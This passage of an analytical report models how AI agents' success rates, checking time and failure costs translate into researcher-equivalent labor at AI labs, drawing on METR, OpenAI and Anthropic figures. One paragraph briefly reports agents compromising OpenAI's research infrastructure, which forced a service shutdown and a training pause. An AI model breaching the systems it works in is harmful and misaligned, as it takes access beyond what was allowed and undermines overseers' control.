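One way to avoid this problem is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. With Fable 5, participants took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result covers only one task and doesn't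 show how either model compares with a person working alone.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate substantially. Suppose 30% of tasks have an uncertain outcome and agents succeed at 46% of the rest. The true rate is 32% if every uncertain task failed and 62% if they all succeeded. Uncertain tasks also likely take people the longest to check, so excluding them removes some of the most expensive work from the sample.

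The classifier's mistakes also affect the measured success rates. If it counted 95% of good work and 10% of bad work as successes, measured rates of 46% and 35% would correspond to true rates of 42% and 29%. The second is just below the example agent's break-even rate of 30%. A person could judge a random sample of the same tasks to estimate how large the correction should be.

The task lengths are also estimates, and they depend heavily on who is assumed to be doing the task. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced staff, a task it counts as three hours could take 15 to 54 hours on METR's scale. That alone would shrink Naam's 33-fold gap to about twofold to sevenfold. If the estimates describe newcomers, the gap would not change.

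Random errors in the estimated task lengths instead make success appear to fall more slowly with length, because they put some short tasks in the long band and some long tasks in the short one. If the variance of the errors is a third of the variance of the true lengths, both on a logarithmic scale, a true slope of 0.6 looks like about 0.45, and the 80% horizon appears to be an eighth of the 50% horizon rather than a fifth. Part of the low 80% horizon at OpenAI could therefore come from the way it estimated task lengths.

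### Checking time and undetected errors

OpenAI's data give a success rate for each of two ranges of task length and a daily total for agent spending. To calculate the cost of an attempt from that total, a lab would also need the number of attempts and their lengths. The largest gap in the data is the time researchers spend checking. The table shows the cost of an hour of finished work at the October success rates, assuming failures do no damage.

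| Attempt cost and checking cost, as shares of the human price | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 5% | $26 | $34 |
| 10% and 20% | $98 | $129 |
| 10% and 40% | $163 | $214 |

The first row describes cheap attempts at work with good tests, and the last describes work that someone has to read closely. If an attempt costs 10% of the human price, delegating a 3-hour task saves money only if checking the result takes less than about 65 minutes. For a 6-hour task, the limit is 90 minutes. OpenAI could find out whether its reviews are within these limits by recording how long its researchers spend on them.

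The cost of undetected errors is harder to observe. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results on 6 October. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Other people can find such an error by reading the proof, but a mistake in an experiment may go unnoticed until someone tries to build on the result.

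Some failures cause damage beyond the task itself. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. If an interruption like this cost $10 million and happened once in 100,000 attempts, it would add $100 to the cost of the average attempt. At a 46% success rate, that would raise the cost of a finished 3-hour task from $293 to $511, more than the $450 a human would charge.

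The cost of a stoppage also depends on what else the lab can do with its computers. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August because of their possible hacking abilities, the computing allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, though OpenAI still lost progress on Astra.

A lab could estimate its rate of undetected errors by re-examining a random sample of accepted results. If about 10% are wrong, a sample of 384 would measure the rate to within about three percentage points. For 3-hour tasks, re-examining each result for an hour and a half would cost about $86,000 in total, as much as the median OpenAI researcher's agents use in 36 days.

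## From cost per task to researcher-equivalents

Researchers spend some of their time on short tasks that an agent usually completes and some on long ones that it usually fails. To turn an agent's success curve into an amount of labor, a lab needs to know how its researchers' hours divide among tasks of different lengths. Suppose 20% of the hours go to 1-hour tasks, 30% to 4-hour tasks, 30% to 16-hour tasks and 20% to 80-hour tasks. This mix is invented, like the example agent, but a lab could estimate its own from project records.

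### Counting the hours an agent can do

The simplest conversion treats every task shorter than the time horizon as automated. The example agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours, so this rule counts the 1-hour and 4-hour tasks, which make up 50% of the hours. Its 80% horizon is 2 hours, so using that horizon counts only the 1-hour tasks, and the share falls to 20%. The results differ because the agent succeeds at 69% of 4-hour tasks, but the rule treats them as either fully automated or not automated at all.

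Weighting the hours by the agent's success rate avoids this problem. The rates at the four lengths are 88%, 69%, 40% and 14%, so

0.2 × 88% + 0.3 × 69% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.2 × 14% = 53%

Weighting the success rate by hours rather than by tasks is important. A thousand hours of this mix contain 200 one-hour tasks, 75 four-hour tasks, about 19 sixteen-hour tasks and two or three eighty-hour tasks. The agent would succeed at 79% of the tasks on the first try, but those tasks contain only 53% of the hours.

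All three rules leave out the price of the agent's work. If automated hours cost nothing, researchers could spend all their time on the remaining work, and their output would rise by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.53), or 2.1. The all-or-nothing rule gives a factor of 2 with the 50% horizon and 1.25 with the 80% horizon.

### Pricing the mix

A conversion by cost gives the agent only the tasks it finishes for less than a human paid $150 an hour. An attempt and its check cost 30% of that, or $45 for each hour of task length. If the lab retries until the agent succeeds, and the tries are independent with success rate p, an hour of finished work costs $45 / p. If a researcher takes over after one failure, it costs $45 + (1 − p) × $150. A failure cost of d = 2.5 adds $375 for each hour of a failed task, which raises the second cost to $45 + (1 − p) × $525.

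| Task length | Share of hours | Retry until success | Researcher takes over | Researcher takes over, d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20% | $51 | $63 | $108 |
| 4 hours | 30% | $65 | $92 | $150 (human) |
| 16 hours | 30% | $113 | $135 | $150 (human) |
| 80 hours | 20% | $150 (human) | $150 (human) | $150 (human) |
| Average per hour | | $94 | $111 | $142 |
| Output per dollar | | 1.60 | 1.36 | 1.06 |

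The averages weight each row by its share of the hours, and the last row divides $150 by each average. A budget that used to pay for 100 researchers would now buy the finished work of 160, 136 or 106. In the first case, the budget pays for 32 researchers to do the 80-hour tasks and the equivalent of 45 to check the agent's work. The remaining 23 salaries are spent on the agent's attempts.

The middle figure is a safer guide than the first when failures do no damage, because it doesn't depend on how retries turn out.

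Keeping some tasks for humans matters too. If the lab gave the agent every task and retried until it succeeded, the 80-hour tasks would cost $317 an hour and output per dollar would be only 1.18 times the human level. With one try per task and d = 2.5, delegating everything would roughly halve output.

### Why failure cost moves the answer more than the horizon does

Doubling the example agent's 50% horizon to 20 hours raises output per dollar from 1.36 to 1.54 if a researcher takes over after a failure. Raising the failure cost d from 0 to 2.5 lowers it from 1.36 to 1.06. To get back to 1.36 at the higher failure cost, the agent would need an 80-hour horizon, which would take three doublings, or about 11 months at the latest pace.

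Failure cost has a large effect because it raises the required success rate, and an agent's success rate falls so slowly with task length that reaching a higher rate requires much shorter tasks. When the failure cost d rises from 0 to 2.5, the break-even success rate rises from 30% to 80%. On the example agent's curve, this shortens the longest task worth delegating from 27 hours to 2, a factor of 13, whereas doubling the agent's horizon only doubles that limit.

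The failure cost also raises the price of the work the lab still delegates. The agent fails at 12% of 1-hour tasks, so $375 of damage per failure adds $45 to the average price, raising it from $63 to $108. Even a modest failure cost of d = 0.4 lowers output per dollar to 1.23, about the same as with harmless failures and half the horizon.

These figures assume that d is the same for every kind of task. In practice, failures might cost a lab little in exploratory code and a lot in data pipelines, so the lab would do better to calculate a separate average for each kind of task than to choose one threshold for all of them.

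### Human attention as a limit

Pricing an hour of checking at $150 assumes the lab can always hire another reviewer at that rate. People who can judge frontier research are scarce, and training one takes years. If a lab has a fixed number of reviewers, their time limits how much agent work it can use.

The example agent's reviewer spends 20% of the task's length checking each attempt, and a fraction p of the checked attempts are good. Each hour of checking therefore yields p / 0.2 hours of finished work.

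| Task length | Finished work per hour of checking | Value of that work, less the cost of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4.0 hours | $526 |
| 10 hours | 2.5 hours | $300 |
| 40 hours | 1.2 hours | $99 |

The last column shows the value of finished work at $150 an hour, minus $75 for the attempts a reviewer can check in an hour. A lab short of reviewers should have them check short tasks first, because an hour of review is worth more than five times as much on those as on 40-hour tasks. Reviewers would be more useful doing research themselves than checking 40-hour tasks.

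Running more copies of the agent doesn't raise these figures. Suppose a copy takes two hours to attempt a 10-hour task. The check also takes two hours, so one full-time reviewer can keep up with one copy. With a hundred copies and one reviewer, 99% of the attempts would go unread. A hundred full-time reviewers could approve at most the work of 250 researchers on tasks of this length.

Suppose attempts are free and the lab can run as many as it likes. Each hour of finished work still takes 0.23 hours of checking on 1-hour tasks, 0.29 on 4-hour tasks and 0.50 on 16-hour tasks. On 80-hour tasks, checking would take 1.41 hours per finished hour, so people do those tasks themselves. Across the whole mix, each finished hour takes an average of 0.48 human hours, so 100 researchers can produce at most the work of 207. If a researcher takes over after each failure, the limit is 152.

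Doubling the agent's horizon to 20 hours would raise the 207 to 250. Halving the time each check takes would raise it to 354, partly because even the 80-hour tasks would then be worth delegating. A lab with plenty of compute may therefore gain more from better tests and clearer agent reports than from a more capable model.

Some measurements already use human time as the denominator. METR did this in its pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, which fixed the hours of active work and so measured what people accomplished in that time. In February, METR (2026) looked at 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code the month before. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI, and METR divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven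 people.

That range includes the 4.0 for the example agent's 2-hour tasks. But it covers only the work that staff chose to give to an agent. If that work would take up half of a researcher's week without an agent, doing it 13 times faster would multiply total output by only 1.9.

### Comparing what agents and people spend

METR's July note on capability metrics starts from two curves instead of success rates on tasks of different lengths. One curve shows the score an agent reaches on a problem at each level of spending, and the other shows the score a human reaches on the same problem. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the curves cross, but the note also describes measures that are closer to an amount of labor.

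One measure fixes a score and divides the human's cost of reaching it by the agent's. If the score is a correctly finished task and the lab retries until it gets one, the example agent's ratio is 2.7 on 2-hour tasks, 1.7 on 10-hour tasks and 0.8 on 40-hour tasks. A single ratio would describe the agent at every score only if its cost were always the same multiple of the human's. The ratio is undefined for a score that the agent can't reach at any cost.

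Another measure is the largest amount of money an agent can save. If s_A(x) is the agent's score after spending x, and s_H⁻¹ gives what a human would have to spend for that score, then

expenditure saving = the largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x

In the apple-picking example, switching from the agent to people at the best point saves $1,160 ($2,510 − $1,350), or just under eight hours of a researcher's pay. The expenditure horizon in the same example is $3,400, or 23 hours of pay. Treating the horizon as a quantity of labor would therefore overstate what the agent saves the lab by a factor of about three.

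The third approach sends each task to whichever producer is cheaper, as Erol and colleagues do. The task-mix calculation does this by length, which is a crude guide because an agent may always succeed at one 16-hour task and never at another. If every task were one the agent always completes or one it never completes, and the lab could tell which, the lab would pay 30% of the human price for the 53% of hours the agent can do and the full price for the rest. It would get 1.59 times the output per dollar. Without that knowledge, the figure is 1.36. Weighting hours by success is therefore reasonable for a lab that knows which tasks its agents can do, as long as the conversion also includes the cost of attempts and checks.

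METR's note also warns that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can help more than raising it from 40% to 45%. This is true for a chain of ten unchecked steps, where going from 95% to 100% on each step raises the chance of completing the whole chain from 60% to 100%, while going from 40% to 45% leaves it close to zero. When every 10-hour task is checked, the lower gain helps more. The example agent's cost per finished task falls by $125 when success rises from 40% to 45%, but by only $24 when it rises from 95% to 100%.

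### METR's assessment of Anthropic

These conversions all start from single tasks. Another approach is to measure how much a whole company's research has sped up, then estimate how much labor would explain the speedup. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR took the first step at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

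METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times instead. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

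Different reasonable choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Adding recent unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

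METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It had the right to remove any information that wasn't public. According to METR, Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

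The redactions make METR's conclusion hard to verify, but they are weak evidence that it is wrong. Anthropic's own account supports METR's conclusion. The company reported publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report as less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

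### The share of research that Claude leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate looks more like the 53% from the task mix.

Converting this share into labor requires the same prices as before. If the work Claude led had cost nothing, and people had done the other 74% at their old speed, output would have risen by a factor of 1 / 0.74, or 1.35. If attempts and checks had instead cost 30% as much as human work, as with the example agent, the factor would have been 1.22, so the pace of research would not have doubled in either case.

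The likely explanation is that AI also speeds up work that people lead. If a researcher designs an experiment and has Claude write half the code, that work doesn't count toward the 26%, but the researcher still finishes sooner. For total output to rise to 3.5 times its previous level, for example, the other 74% would have to go 2.6 times as fast, even if the work Claude led took no human time. The 26% therefore measures how much of its research Anthropic has handed to Claude to direct, and leaves out much of the labor that AI contributes.

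### Why equal labor need not mean equal progress

A lab with twice as much labor doesn't make discoveries twice as fast, because it also needs computing to test its ideas. Kwa (2026), writing in July for himself and not for METR, uses a formula that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed:

research speed = labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

If computing stays the same, doubling research speed takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labor. The example agent's output multipliers of 1.60, 1.36 and 1.06 would raise research speed by 30%, 18% and 3%, respectively.

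Kwa used the formula to interpret another internal figure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's staff were contributing eight times as much code a day as they had before 2025, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of a researcher's time and that AI didn't help with the other half. In a simple model where output is the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times the code gives an estimated √8, or about 2.8, times the output per researcher.

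Kwa found that the estimate hardly depends on how useful extra code is without more thinking to go with it. If thinking were a strict bottleneck, rational researchers would at most have doubled their code, because they couldn't have used more even if they spent every hour thinking. They wrote eight times as much, so the extra code must have been worth something. Across a wide range of assumptions between a strict bottleneck and easy substitution, the estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

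The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for similar work when they could use AI. Adjusting for that, and for AI helping less with high-stakes code, brings Kwa's estimate down to about 2. Researchers also use agents to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a chart of a project's dependencies. Kwa settled on about 2.5, which would make research 1.7 times as fast. METR (2026) tried to separate these effects in a May survey that asked people about the value of their work as well as its speed. A conversion based on human time counts all the hours the chart would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have paid for it.

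Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the increase in labor behind METR's estimated acceleration must be much larger than the acceleration itself. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to account for the whole acceleration. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to advance three times as fast if they used to supply half of it, or 2.5 times as fast if they used to supply two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's figure. She treats labor and experiments as equally important, so labor has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

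Sustaining the faster pace takes still more help from AI, because researchers find the easy improvements first and faster progress uses them up sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing compensated for this. Staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI's help has to keep increasing to maintain the higher speed. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report. Such self-reports deserve caution, since developers in METR's earlier trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

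The estimates assume that computing for experiments didn't speed up along with labor. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company has good reason to buy more computing when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. This experiment compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. Greenblatt's formula gives a speedup of 2 times if labor and experiment compute both double, but 1.46 times if only labor doubles. Tadepalli concludes that AI labor accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's 80%.

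| Assumption about the doubling | Increase in labor needed |
|---|---|
| Experiment compute grows as much as labor | 2 times |
| Greenblatt's formula, no extra compute | 3.5 times |
| Cotra, at the start of the acceleration | 4 to 9 times |
| Cotra, to sustain it | about 10 times |

The same doubling of progress could therefore reflect anywhere from two to ten times as much labor. Outsiders can't easily learn how much Anthropic's experiment compute has grown, but the company could narrow the range by publishing that information. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the exercise midway.

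The example agent can't reach most of the range. Even if it never failed, each attempt and check would cost 30% of the human price, so its output per dollar couldn't exceed 3.3 times the human level. On the same task mix, an agent with a 40-hour horizon, roughly that of the best public models in November, would reach 2.2 times the human level with independent retries, 1.8 times if a researcher takes over, and 1.2 times if d is 2.5. If Anthropic has ten times as much labor, its checks must be far cheaper than the example's, or AI must be helping with most of the work people still do themselves.

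The two kinds of estimate also measure different things. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defined a fourfold acceleration as help worth as much as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, and described such a speed-up as very unlikely at the time. Cotra similarly compares a tenfold gain to researchers living through ten days for every day outside. Ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because they have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

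Converting by cost counts researcher-equivalents in the weaker sense of additional people. A project of five 10-hour tasks, each of which needs the result of the one before, takes a researcher 50 hours. The example agent needs two tries per task on average, and each try takes two hours to run and two to check, so the project takes 40 hours even if a reviewer is always available. The agent's work is 40% cheaper, but the project finishes only 20% sooner. If the five tasks were unrelated and the lab had enough reviewers, it could run all the attempts at once and save much more time.
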